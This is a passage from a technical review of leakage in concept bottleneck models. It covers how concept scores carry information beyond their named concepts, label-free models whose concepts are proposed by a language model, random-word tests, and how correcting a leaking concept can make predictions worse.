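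An early experiment showed how much information can get through this way. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained CBMs on the knee X-rays with one concept each, so the label predictor had to grade the arthritis from a single number. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from the concept's true value. The table shows the root mean square error in grades, averaged over five training runs, with λ = 1 for the joint models.

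| Concept used | Joint | Sequential | Independent | True concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
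| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80. Joint models with one concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. The choice of concept made little difference. The true values of concepts 8 and 10 are among the worst predictors of the grade, yet the joint models that used them had the lowest errors. In each one-concept model, the score labeled as one sign of arthritis had become a rough estimate of the grade.

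Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only way to get a CBM that works as intended. They reasoned that sequential and independent training give the encoder no reason to learn about the answer, and described those models' errors as similar to the errors from the true concept. But the sequential model did better than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and tied on the other. The standard deviations were all below 0.01, so the differences are unlikely to be chance, and the concept scores seem to have carried extra information even though the encoder got no feedback about the answer.

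Havasi and colleagues later measured how lowering λ affects the concepts in joint bird models. At λ = 1, species accuracy was 75.4 percent, and the model got all 112 attributes right for 47.7 percent of photographs. At λ = 0.01, species accuracy rose to 82.1 percent, but the model got all the attributes right for only 0.1 percent of photographs. That 0.1 percent is less dramatic than it looks, because a model that got each attribute right 94 percent of the time, with independent errors, would also get all 112 right for only about 0.1 percent of photographs. Still, species accuracy rose while concept accuracy fell. Missing concepts cannot explain this result, because these attributes determine the species.

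### Leakage without feedback about the answer

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested sequential training, in which the encoder learns the concepts first and then stays fixed while the label predictor learns from its scores. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using two concepts that should not have helped, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images, so the true value of both concepts was always 0. Odd and even digits were equally common, so a label predictor working from the true concepts would be right half the time. The trained model was right 69 percent of the time.

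The extra information comes from how a classifier computes its score. In its last step, a typical encoder multiplies a list of internal features h by weights w and adds a constant b, which gives the logit w·h + b. The decision boundary is where the logit equals 0, and the size of the logit is the distance from h to that boundary multiplied by the length of w. The true concept records only which side of the boundary an image is on, whereas the logit also records how far away it is.

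Suppose each image is fully described by two numbers, a and b, drawn independently from the same distribution and equally likely to be positive or negative. The concepts are "a is positive" and "b is positive", and the answer is whether a is greater than b. If only one concept is true, the answer is certain. If both or neither are true, both answers are equally likely, so the best possible accuracy from the true concepts is 75 percent. Now suppose an encoder trained only on the concepts produces the logits 3a and 3b. A label predictor that subtracts one logit from the other gets every answer right.

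In the digit experiment, no image was a 4 or a 5, so every image should have been on the same side of both boundaries, but some were further away than others. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the two scores closely tracked the direction in which the images varied most, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.67. That direction alone was enough to correctly classify 86 percent of the digits as odd or even, so the scores gave the label predictor an imprecise version of useful information. Nobody would normally train an encoder on concepts that never occur, so the 69 percent result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate typical leakage.

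They also tested a more ordinary case, in which each data point had two features and belonged to exactly one of three concepts. The boundary between the two possible answers cut across the concepts.

| What the label predictor received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Sequential encoder's scores, squeezed into the range 0 to 1 | 89.5% |
| Sequential encoder's scores, unbounded | 95.9% |
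| The two original features | 99.3% |

The encoder with unbounded scores identified the right concept only 87.0 percent of the time, but its scores produced far more accurate answers than the true concepts did. Because each point belongs to exactly one concept, the three scores amount to two independent numbers, which are enough to reconstruct the two features almost intact. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that this high accuracy does not show that the concepts are relevant to the task. For example, if a model predicts Parkinson's disease well from its score for "increased tremors", that does not show that tremors and Parkinson's are associated in the data.

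Because "is a 4" is still a meaningful property of a digit, Mahinpei and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even task with meaningless concepts, using images of 0, 1, 6 and 7. For each concept, they cut the space of possible images in two at random and labeled one side "true" and the other "false". Soft scores always predicted odd or even better than the zeros and ones did, and with enough random concepts they approached the 99 percent accuracy that a network achieved from the pixels. Accuracy from the zeros and ones also rose with more concepts, but that rise is not leakage in the sense used here, because the concepts' true values also carry that information. The leakage is the gap in accuracy between the soft scores and the zeros and ones.

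Encoders can also keep information that is irrelevant to the answer. Almudévar and colleagues used joint training on each of two sets of generated images and checked how well the concept scores revealed a feature that was neither a concept nor relevant to the task. They measured the share of uncertainty about the feature that the scores removed once the concepts were known. In the first dataset, where the feature was the orientation of the scene, the share was 42.7 percent in an ordinary network and 20.6 percent in a CBM. In the second, where the feature was vertical position, the shares were 11.3 and 7.4 percent. The label predictor cannot use this information, so it is not leakage. However, it supports their diagnosis that ordinary CBM training never penalizes a score for carrying too much information. It also means that the incentive to learn the answer, which is Margeloiu and colleagues'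 explanation, accounts for only part of the surplus.

Independent training doesn't change this, because it produces the same encoder as sequential training. Only the label predictor differs, since under independent training it never learns what a score of 0.85 tends to mean.

### Why accurate probabilities can still leak

Concept scores can leak even when they are calibrated, so a better encoder may not prevent leakage. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency. For example, 80 percent of the images with a score of 0.8 should contain the concept.

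Suppose half of a driving model's images are foggy, and an obstacle appears in half of the foggy images and half of the clear ones. On clear images, the obstacle score is 0.95 or 0.05. On foggy images, where obstacles are harder to see, the score is 0.8 or 0.2. All four scores are calibrated. The usual concept loss is lowest on average when each score equals the true probability, so ordinary concept training pushes the encoder toward these values. But a score of 0.8 or 0.2 also shows that the image is foggy. The score therefore carries 1 bit of information about fog, while the true concept carries 0 bits.

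Now suppose the car should slow down if there is an obstacle or fog. With the true concept alone, the best possible accuracy is 75 percent, because when there is no obstacle the model has to guess whether there is fog. With the score, the model can slow down whenever it is above 0.1. This rule is right for every foggy image and 95 percent of clear ones, or 97.5 percent overall. An engineer who reads the rule might take it for sensible caution about obstacles, since it slows the car when there is more than a 10 percent chance of one, but it mostly detects fog. If a passenger sees that a foggy road is empty and corrects the obstacle score from 0.2 to 0, the car no longer slows down.

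Makonnen and colleagues cite leakage as a reason not to interpret a concept score as the probability that the concept is present. In the fog example, the score is that probability and still leaks. An accurate probability depends on whatever makes the concept hard to see, such as fog, darkness, distance or a dirty lens. Rounding the score would remove that information, but the model would then treat a clear view and a doubtful one alike.

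In practice, concept scores often aren't calibrated. Almudévar and colleagues trained a CBM on points from four mutually exclusive classes, with a separate yes-or-no score for each class. The model often gave the same point scores close to 1 for more than one class. Such errors can give the label predictor more patterns to use, but the fog example shows that fixing them would not be enough to prevent leakage.

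### Missing concepts

Leakage is most useful to a model when the true concepts don't contain enough information to predict the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset with three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. They then trained a joint CBM on only two of the concepts. When those two agree, they determine the answer, and when they disagree, it depends on the third. The best possible accuracy from the two is therefore 75 percent, and the best AUC is 0.875. (An appendix to the paper gives the maximum accuracy as about 83 percent, which seems to be a mistake.) A network trained on the true values of the two concepts reached exactly 75 percent and 0.875, while the CBM reached an AUC of 0.999.

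When Mahinpei and colleagues gave the CBM only two of the three concepts, each score predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score that carried only its own concept would have had an AUC of 0.5. Giving the CBM all three concepts reduced this leakage, but each score still predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6.

Another explanation is that the bottleneck is too narrow. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), Sawada and Nakamura proposed that leakage arises because the concept layer is much smaller than the image's features, so they added unnamed variables. Mahinpei and colleagues similarly added one unnamed variable to the model with two concepts, hoping it would learn the missing third. It did not do so reliably, predicting the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs,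 and it sometimes contained information about the two named concepts instead. Adding variables does not stop leakage by itself, because nothing in the training determines how information is divided among them.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the practical effect of missing concepts with a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts record. If the images contain any evidence of spread, training can push that information into the score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's estimate of whether the cancer has spread.

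One experiment tested the effect of missing concepts by removing some from five datasets. With every concept available, a label predictor trained on the true concept values was at least 99.9 percent accurate. The table shows how far accuracy fell after the removal.

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy from true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | 2 of 3 | 78.6% |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 74.9% |
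| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 65.5% |
| Birds | 22 of 112 | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions | 10 of 18 | 84.0% |

The researchers then trained soft CBMs on each dataset with low, intermediate and high values of λ. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the models with missing concepts leaked more than those with complete sets. At low λ, the models with missing concepts predicted the answer about as accurately as the others, so the leaked information made up for the missing concepts. At high λ, their accuracy fell. These results confirmed what researchers had argued since 2021 and measured the leakage, which earlier work had mostly inferred from accuracy that was too high.

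Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score to tell in advance how much information the concepts leave out. The score is I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X), the information that the true concepts carry about the answer divided by the information that the concepts and the input carry together, and it is 1 when the concept set is complete. In the driving example with obstacles, wet roads and slopes, it is 0.70/0.954, or about 0.74. On the bird data, the score reached 1 before all the concepts were in use, because some attributes, such as the color of a hidden belly, aren't visible in the photograph. Adding them improves predictions from the true concepts, but the image contains no information about them that could leak.

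By 2026 the debate had moved from whether missing concepts cause leakage to whether that leakage is bad. Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft CBMs on the bird data with different numbers of concepts and found that removing concepts hurt independently trained models more than models that leak. He agrees that missing concepts cause leakage, but argues that a model with an incomplete set of concepts needs some leakage to be accurate.

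### When a stage of the model is too simple

Even a complete concept set can leak if the label predictor can't compute the answer from it. Many CBMs use a linear label predictor, which multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds the results, because a person can read the weights. But some simple rules are beyond it. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear predictor can get all four combinations right from the true concepts. With joint training, however, the encoder can shift its scores until a linear rule works:

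| Concepts present | First score | Second score | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| First only | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Second only | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | No |

Each score still rounds to the right value, and the answer is "yes" whenever the sum is above 1.25. The scores in the last row are low because the answer is "no", but a user would think that the model was unsure about both concepts. The encoder has already computed part of the answer that the label predictor is supposed to compute from the concepts.

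Parisini and colleagues tested this on three of their datasets by making the answers depend on the concepts in a more complicated way, while keeping the label predictor linear. This increased leakage in seven of nine combinations of dataset and λ, and raising λ generally wasn't enough to compensate. They could not run the test on the bird or skin lesion datasets, because a linear predictor is already almost perfect on both.

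One of the three datasets, the synthetic table, has a problem. Its new rule requires c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ to be at least 2, which means the third concept must be present along with at least one of the others. A linear predictor can compute that exactly by checking whether c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ is at least 3, yet the paper reports that a linear predictor was only 68.7 percent accurate on the true concepts. Either the paper misprints the rule or the predictor wasn't fully trained. This dataset supplies three of the nine combinations, so the evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for missing concepts.

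A more flexible label predictor removes this pressure but is also better at finding patterns in the scores. Kalampalikis and colleagues attribute leakage partly to label predictors that use concepts irrelevant to the answer. In the digit experiment, for example, the label predictor couldn't have used the scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" if it had no connection to them.

The encoder can also be too simple. Most encoders predict each concept separately, so they can't express how concepts depend on each other. Havasi and colleagues give the example of "fur" and "scales", which no animal has together. Suppose an encoder can't tell which of the two an animal has and gives both a score of 0.5. If the scores are treated as independent probabilities, there is a one in four chance that the animal has both. A soft CBM's label predictor can learn during training that two scores of 0.5 always mean one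 or the other, but a hard CBM discards the scores before predicting the label. Havasi and colleagues offer this as a reason soft models can be more accurate than hard ones even when the concept set is complete.

Interconcept leakage can also serve as a backup. If the "wet road" score also carries some information about obstacles, the label predictor can partly recover when the obstacle score is wrong. Parisini and colleagues suggest that this is one reason leakage between concepts arises. Their experiments used only encoders that could learn the concepts well, so there are no comparable counts for this cause.

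### Scores with more room than the concept needs

A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, but a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and a logit can take any real value. In principle, logits and probabilities carry the same information, because each can be calculated from the other, but the label predictor can use that information more easily when it receives logits. For example, logits of 7 and 9 correspond to probabilities of 0.9991 and 0.9999. The concept loss is nearly the same for both, so the encoder can output either with almost no penalty. The two values differ by 2 if a linear label predictor receives logits, but by less than 0.001 if it receives probabilities. This fits the result from Mahinpei and colleagues' three-concept dataset, where accuracy fell from 95.9 to 89.5 percent when they mapped the scores into the range from 0 to 1.

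Parisini and colleagues measured leakage in soft and logit CBMs as they increased λ. At very low λ, both kinds leaked heavily and to a similar degree. Leakage fell at first, which confirmed the 2020 finding that weakly supervised concepts respond badly to correction. It then leveled off above zero, and the minimum was higher for logit CBMs than for soft ones on every dataset.

Raising λ above about 10 sometimes made training favor the concepts so heavily that models failed to learn the task. On the synthetic table, for example, only three of five training runs reached 90 percent accuracy with λ at 10, 20 or 50. For soft models on 3dshapes, leakage rose again as λ increased, to well above its minimum. Each type of model therefore has a range of λ that works best, and finding it means measuring leakage as well as accuracy. These results revised the simpler view that a designer can trade accuracy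 for clean concepts just by turning up λ.

### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models have the most room for extra information, because they pass the label predictor a vector for each concept (16 numbers in the versions that Parisini and colleagues trained), and the concept loss applies only to the probability p.

The accuracy of these models depended on that extra information. Models whose vectors carried more information about the answer were more accurate, whereas concept accuracy had no clear relationship with answer accuracy. The 2022 paper that introduced the design had already found that removing up to 90 percent of the bird concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. It presented this as a strength, since the design was meant for incomplete concept sets. Parisini and colleagues take it to show that the model relies on something other than its concepts. Both interpretations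 are reasonable, but only the second bears on whether a user can trust the concept names.

Almudévar and colleagues found more mixed results. They tested how much the concept layer revealed about features that helped determine the answer but weren't on the concept list. On one set of generated images, the concept layer of a concept embedding model removed 43.2 percent of the uncertainty about such a feature, compared with 28.1 percent for a CBM and 35.0 percent for an ordinary network. On another set, the embedding model removed slightly less than the CBM, 15.8 against 18.1 percent, and on bird images the two were almost the same. Vectors make leakage easier, but the amount also depends on the data.

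Stronger concept supervision does not prevent leakage, because it moves information about other concepts into each concept's vector. Parisini and colleagues found no combination of settings that both improved concept learning and reduced this interconcept leakage. When they plotted the vectors for one concept, the points clustered by the values of other concepts.

Alignment leakage, in which the vector that matches the concept's true value contains more information about the answer than the other vector does, was also higher with more random corrections during training and stronger concept supervision.

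This may help explain why concept embedding models respond so well to correction. When trained without random corrections, they respond only mildly, which suggests that their vectors may encode the concept itself quite weakly. When they are trained with random corrections, a later correction may improve the answer partly because it selects the vector with more information about the answer, not only because it gives the label predictor the right concept.

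It could also make corrections unreliable. The encoder computes both vectors from the image before any correction, so it can only favor the vector for the value it predicts. If it misses an obstacle, the vector for "absent" would be the more informative one. A user who corrected the mistake would replace it with the less informative one, so corrections would help least when the encoder was wrong. This is an inference from how the training works, not a measured result.

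## Concepts named by a language model instead of labelled by people

Labeling thousands of images with dozens of concepts is expensive, and most datasets have no concept labels. Since about 2022, researchers have therefore built CBMs in which one pretrained model proposes the concepts and another scores them, so nobody has to annotate images. Because CTL and similar measures require concept labels, researchers have often checked label-free models for leakage by replacing the concept names with nonsense and measuring how much accuracy remains.

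### From class names to concept scores

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) builds a typical model of this kind to recognize 200 actions, such as frying and pedaling, in photographs.

1. They asked GPT-3, a language model, for the most important features for recognizing each action, the things most commonly seen around it, and a broader category it belongs to.
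2. They dropped names that were too long, too similar to an action (which would give away the answer) or too similar to another name. This left 1,976 names, mostly objects and places such as "kettle", "piano" and "beach". A last filter dropped names that matched no images well.
3. They scored each photograph against each name with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and turns a phrase into another list of the same length. The concept score is the similarity between the two lists.
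4. They trained a linear label predictor to predict the action from the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

Other designs change the third step. The original label-free CBM, from 2023, takes features from any image network and trains a linear encoder to imitate CLIP's similarities. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, replace CLIP with an object detector that has to locate each concept in the training images. One reason they give is that the names can be unsuitable for images, such as "loud music" in the label-free CBM.

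### Why the names can be idle

A CLIP score is the dot product t·z, where z is the image's embedding and t is the embedding of the concept's name. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in z, and the name only determines the weights.

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and a driving model's only concepts are two words from Roman law, "emperor" and "magistrate". If the embeddings of these words are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the scores are:

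emperor = z₁ + z₂
magistrate = z₁ − z₂

The two scores contain the whole embedding, because z₁ = (emperor + magistrate)/2 and z₂ = (emperor − magistrate)/2. Suppose the best linear rule for the embedding is to brake when z₁ − 3z₂ is above zero. The label predictor can apply the same rule by braking when 2 × magistrate − emperor is above zero. An engineer who read these weights would conclude that the car brakes for magistrates and drives on for emperors.

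The same reasoning works for an embedding z of d numbers. When the names' embeddings are the rows of a matrix T, the list of scores is s = Tz. If d of the names are linearly independent, meaning that none of their embeddings is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix T⁺ recovers the embedding exactly as z = T⁺s. Any linear rule w·z + b then equals (wT⁺)·s + b, a linear rule on the scores, and every linear rule on the scores is also a linear rule on the embedding. So every concept list with d independent names gives the label predictor the same set of possible linear rules, whatever the words mean.

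This is leakage, since no driving scene contains a magistrate and the true concept gives no information about braking. The names still affect which rule the model learns when there is a penalty on the weights, because the penalty makes some rules easier to reach than others.

With fewer than d concepts, the label predictor can only approximate the rule. Srivastava and colleagues proved a limit on the average squared error E when a model with k concepts computes its scores with random weights:

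E ≤ λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and E = 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the variance of the embeddings in the direction where they vary most, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights of the original rule. The proof uses the fact that k random directions capture, on average, a share k/d of those squared weights. With 128 concepts for 512 dimensions, the limit falls by only a quarter. Accuracy can recover much faster, because a classifier only has to rank the right class first, not reproduce the rule's exact output.

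Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, state a similar result for classification. It assumes that the image embeddings are linearly separable, meaning that some linear rule classifies all of them correctly, and that the concept vectors are random. An ordinary CBM's scores then remain separable with high probability once the number of concepts is at least proportional to d. They don't give a proof, but for d or more concepts the result follows from recovering the embedding. With fewer, it would need a further condition, such as a wide gap between the classes. (They also argue that a model that divides its concepts among the nodes of a decision tree needs that many at every node, which is the basis of their proposed remedy.)

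### Tests with random words

Wang and Paschke tested this with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from an English word list. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy was 63.5 percent with 8 random phrases, 89.8 percent with 64 and 92.6 percent with 512. A linear classifier on CLIP's 512-number embedding, without concepts, reached 94.6 percent.

They also compared random phrases with the names from LaBo, a 2023 method that asks a language model for concepts and selects an informative and varied subset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

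| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | LaBo's names | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 77.5 |
| Actions (UCF-101) | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 95.0 |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 71.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 75.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 73.0 |

On ImageNet, where the concepts outnumber the dimensions of the embedding, meaningful names raised accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On birds, they raised it by 13 points, so names can matter when there are fewer concepts than dimensions. But LaBo chooses names partly for how well they tell the classes apart. Its advantage shows that the names correspond to useful directions in the embedding, which is weaker than showing that the scores measure what the names describe. In one example from Wang and Paschke, the concepts that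 a CBM used to recognize a cat included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested models that learn to imitate the similarity scores. They used one concept list of random strings, such as "hboxpfschan", and another of words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. With linear encoders, both lists gave more than 85 percent accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet. They call this the linearity problem, because a linear encoder followed by a linear label predictor is equivalent to a single linear classifier.

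As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step inside the encoder. Using irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, which they interpret as a sign that predictions now depend on the concepts. But the model with relevant concepts was about 85 percent accurate, so the one with irrelevant concepts was still right about 60 percent of the time, on a task where guessing would be right 1 percent of the time. There is also reason to doubt that the remedy can be complete, because the encoder learns to imitate similarity scores that are linear projections of the image-text model's embedding. The better it imitates them, the closer the label predictor comes to having that embedding. Tapli and colleagues say that their final models still need checking for leakage.

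They also proposed a way to screen concept lists before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them to probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. With an image-text model called SAIL, the entropy on the 100-class task was 3.66 for names from GPT-3, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings, close to the maximum of 4.61. But with CLIP, GPT-3's names and Roman law were practically tied at 4.48. On birds, CLIP gave Roman law a slightly better entropy (4.42) than the attributes people had chosen (4.46). The screening is therefore unreliable with CLIP, which many label-free models use.

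### Sensible names and the sorted-concept gap

Random words are an extreme case. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested names that suit the task. They gave every model the same human-chosen names on three datasets with human concept labels. The tasks were to detect a red pill shape in computer-drawn scenes (42 concepts), predict a celebrity's gender from a photograph (39 concepts) and identify a bird's species (112 concepts).

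Because human labels existed, they could compute a leakage score. They sorted the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest. They then trained two linear classifiers on the first concept alone, on the first two, and so on up to the full list. One classifier received the true values and the other received the model's scores. A classifier that sees only the least relevant concepts should do badly, so if the scores do much better than the true values, they contain information that doesn't belong to those concepts. The measure is

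LEAK = (1/(k·Z)) · Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

where gap_ℓ is the difference between the two classifiers' F1 scores on the first ℓ concepts, k is the number of concepts, and Z is 1 minus the average F1 score from the true values. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.) For example, suppose there are three concepts, and the true values give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 while the model's scores give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85. The positive gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.167 over the three steps. Z is 0.333, so LEAK is 0.5.

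The table gives LEAK for each model, with the F1 score of its answers in brackets.

| Model | Drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.18 (0.99) | 0.41 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.69) |
| CBM with labels from LLaVA | 0.14 (0.54) | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.02 (0.66) |
| LaBo | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.42 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.27) |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.99) | 0.01 (0.68) |
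| VLG-CBM | 0.06 (0.52) | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.02 (0.60) |

LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, was asked about each concept in turn. On faces, every model leaked, including the one with human labels. Classifiers given all 39 concepts did better with the models' scores than with the true values, so the scores must have contained information from outside the list. Debole and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a hypothetical model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the name helps it recognize men. In the CBM with human labels, "big lips" and "bald" seemed to leak most.

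The low values in the table are less reassuring than they look. VLG-CBM leaked little on the drawn shapes, but its answers were almost random, so its scores contained little useful information. On birds, the true attributes already determine the species, so the scores can hardly predict it better than the attributes do. The label-free CBM answered about as well as the CBM with human labels (0.68 against 0.69), although its scores matched the attributes far less well (0.25 against 0.91 on the paper's measure of concept quality). Its scores must have carried information about the species in some other way that LEAK did not detect. The paper describes the concept-quality measure as an AUC, but many of its values are below 0.5, which would be worse than chance, so it is safer to use them only to rank models.

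### Gender information in a list of objects

Tong and colleagues built their action recognizer to test whether a concept layer reduces gender bias. Their 20,792 photographs show nearly equal numbers of men and women, but for a typical action about 62 percent of the people are the same gender. A model can therefore use a person's appearance to guess the action. A concept layer made up mostly of objects and places should, in theory, hide the person's appearance from the label predictor.

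They measured bias amplification, which is how much a model adds to the bias already in the data. First they checked how well a person's gender could be guessed from the model's predicted actions. They then repeated this with the true actions, after adding random errors to make them only as accurate as the model's predictions. The bias amplification is the difference between the two results.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
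|---|---|---|
| CLIP matching images to action names, no training | 30.7% | 7.1% |
| Classifier on CLIP embeddings, no concepts | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| CBM with concepts from GPT-3 | 41.5% | 8.2% |

The concept layer removed only about a twentieth of the amplification. This alone does not prove leakage, because a few of the named concepts, such as "makeup brush", may be associated with gender in the photographs. Stronger evidence came when Tong and colleagues deleted the concepts most closely tied to gender and retrained the label predictor, and gender information came through other concepts instead. Removing the gender-related concepts helped only when they were set to zero after training. The projection argument predicts that other concepts would carry the information, because deleting some concepts removes nothing from the embedding as long as enough independent ones remain.

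### Sparse predictors and visual grounding

Defenders of label-free models point out that the projection argument needs many concepts per decision, whereas a person would use only a few. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. They compared models at an NEC of 5, including a control with an untrained, random concept layer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

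| Dataset and image network | Random concept layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 trained on birds | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

The limit helps on ImageNet with CLIP, where the random layer was right only 18 percent of the time, far less often than the models with meaningful names. But in the last row, the model with five random concepts per class identified the species of 68.9 percent of birds, more than the label-free CBM did with real names. The network in that row had already learned to recognize the species, so even random projections of its embedding reveal a lot about them. The limit also applies to each class separately, so with five weights for each of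 200 species, the label predictor has 1,000 weights, enough to use all 512 random concepts.

A strict limit on the number of concepts makes explanations more faithful to the model's decisions. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class, 49 percent of the label-free CBM's decisions changed, as did 81 percent of LaBo's, but only 0.12 percent of VLG-CBM's, which they had trained with that limit. A sparsity penalty without a strict limit may not be enough. In a model that Tong and colleagues trained with such a penalty, 332 concepts still contributed to the classification of a photograph of someone frying food. The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", but when the model used only the top 25 concepts, its answer changed to "cooking".

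The other defense is visual grounding, which requires a detector to find each concept in the image. VLG-CBM gets its training labels this way, but their quality depends on the images. Debole and colleagues found that the detector's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 0.97 on birds, 0.56 on faces and 0.18 on drawn shapes. Srivastava and colleagues, however, measured only 0.72 on birds.

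Accurate labels would not prevent leakage either. The detector locates a concept only to produce a training label, and the encoder still computes its score from an embedding of the whole image. This may be why VLG-CBM could leak so heavily on faces. The labelling method may also add information about the correct class. For each training image, Srivastava and colleagues run the detector only for concepts that the language model listed for the image's correct class, and they mark all others as absent. If "black cap" is on the list for one species but not for another that also has a black cap, they label the second bird as not having one. The encoder therefore learns a mixture of the concept and the species.

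Srivastava and colleagues also tested VLG-CBM on birds pasted onto photographs of other scenery. Its accuracy fell from 75.8 to 69.8 percent, while an ordinary network's fell from 76.7 to 69.8 percent. Some of the loss may occur because bird parts are harder to recognize against unfamiliar scenery. Even so, the layer of named, visually grounded bird parts gave almost no extra protection against a change of background.

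## Correcting a leaking concept, and whether leakage can be harmless

People who correct a concept expect the answer to improve, or at least not get worse. In a leaking model, a correction can erase information that the label predictor relied on, or leave in place leaked information that conflicts with the corrected value. Researchers agree that both happen. In 2026 they began to argue openly about whether a model can leak and still respond well to corrections.

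### How a true value can make the answer worse

In the coin example, a user who replaces a score of 0.85 with the true value, 1, erases the only sign that the answer is 0. A label predictor that relied on the difference between 0.85 and 0.95 then wrongly outputs 1. The 3dshapes model that lost 67 points of accuracy on true concepts had no side channel, so it probably relied on differences like this one.

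Koh and colleagues attributed such failures to a mismatch between training and use. A label predictor that learned from predicted scores receives true values after a correction, and the two have different distributions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their independently trained knee models learned from true values, yet corrections helped them less when the label predictor was linear than when it was a small neural network. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

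A side channel protects leaked information from being overwritten, because a correction does not touch it. In the model of Kalampalikis and colleagues, for instance, the side channel keeps its predicted value when a user corrects a concept. But a value that stays fixed can become misleading. Suppose a car should brake exactly when there is an obstacle, and its encoder gets "obstacle ahead" wrong in 5 percent of scenes, perhaps because of glare from a low sun. The side channel is a flag that equals 1 in exactly those scenes, and the label predictor reverses the concept score whenever the flag is 1. In 1,000 scenes, this happens:

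| Scenes | Obstacle? | Concept score | Flag | Decision before correction | Decision after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | Yes | 1 | 0 | Brake | Brake |
| 25 | Yes | 0 | 1 | Brake | Drive on (wrong) |
| 475 | No | 0 | 0 | Drive on | Drive on |
| 25 | No | 1 | 1 | Drive on | Brake (wrong) |

Before any correction, all 1,000 decisions are right. After a user replaces every score with its true value, the flag still makes the label predictor reverse the score in 50 scenes, and accuracy falls to 95 percent. Correcting only the wrong scores gives the same result, because each of those 50 corrections turns a right decision into a wrong one. No label predictor could be right both before and after correction, because a score of 1 with the flag at 1 means a clear road before correction and an obstacle after it.

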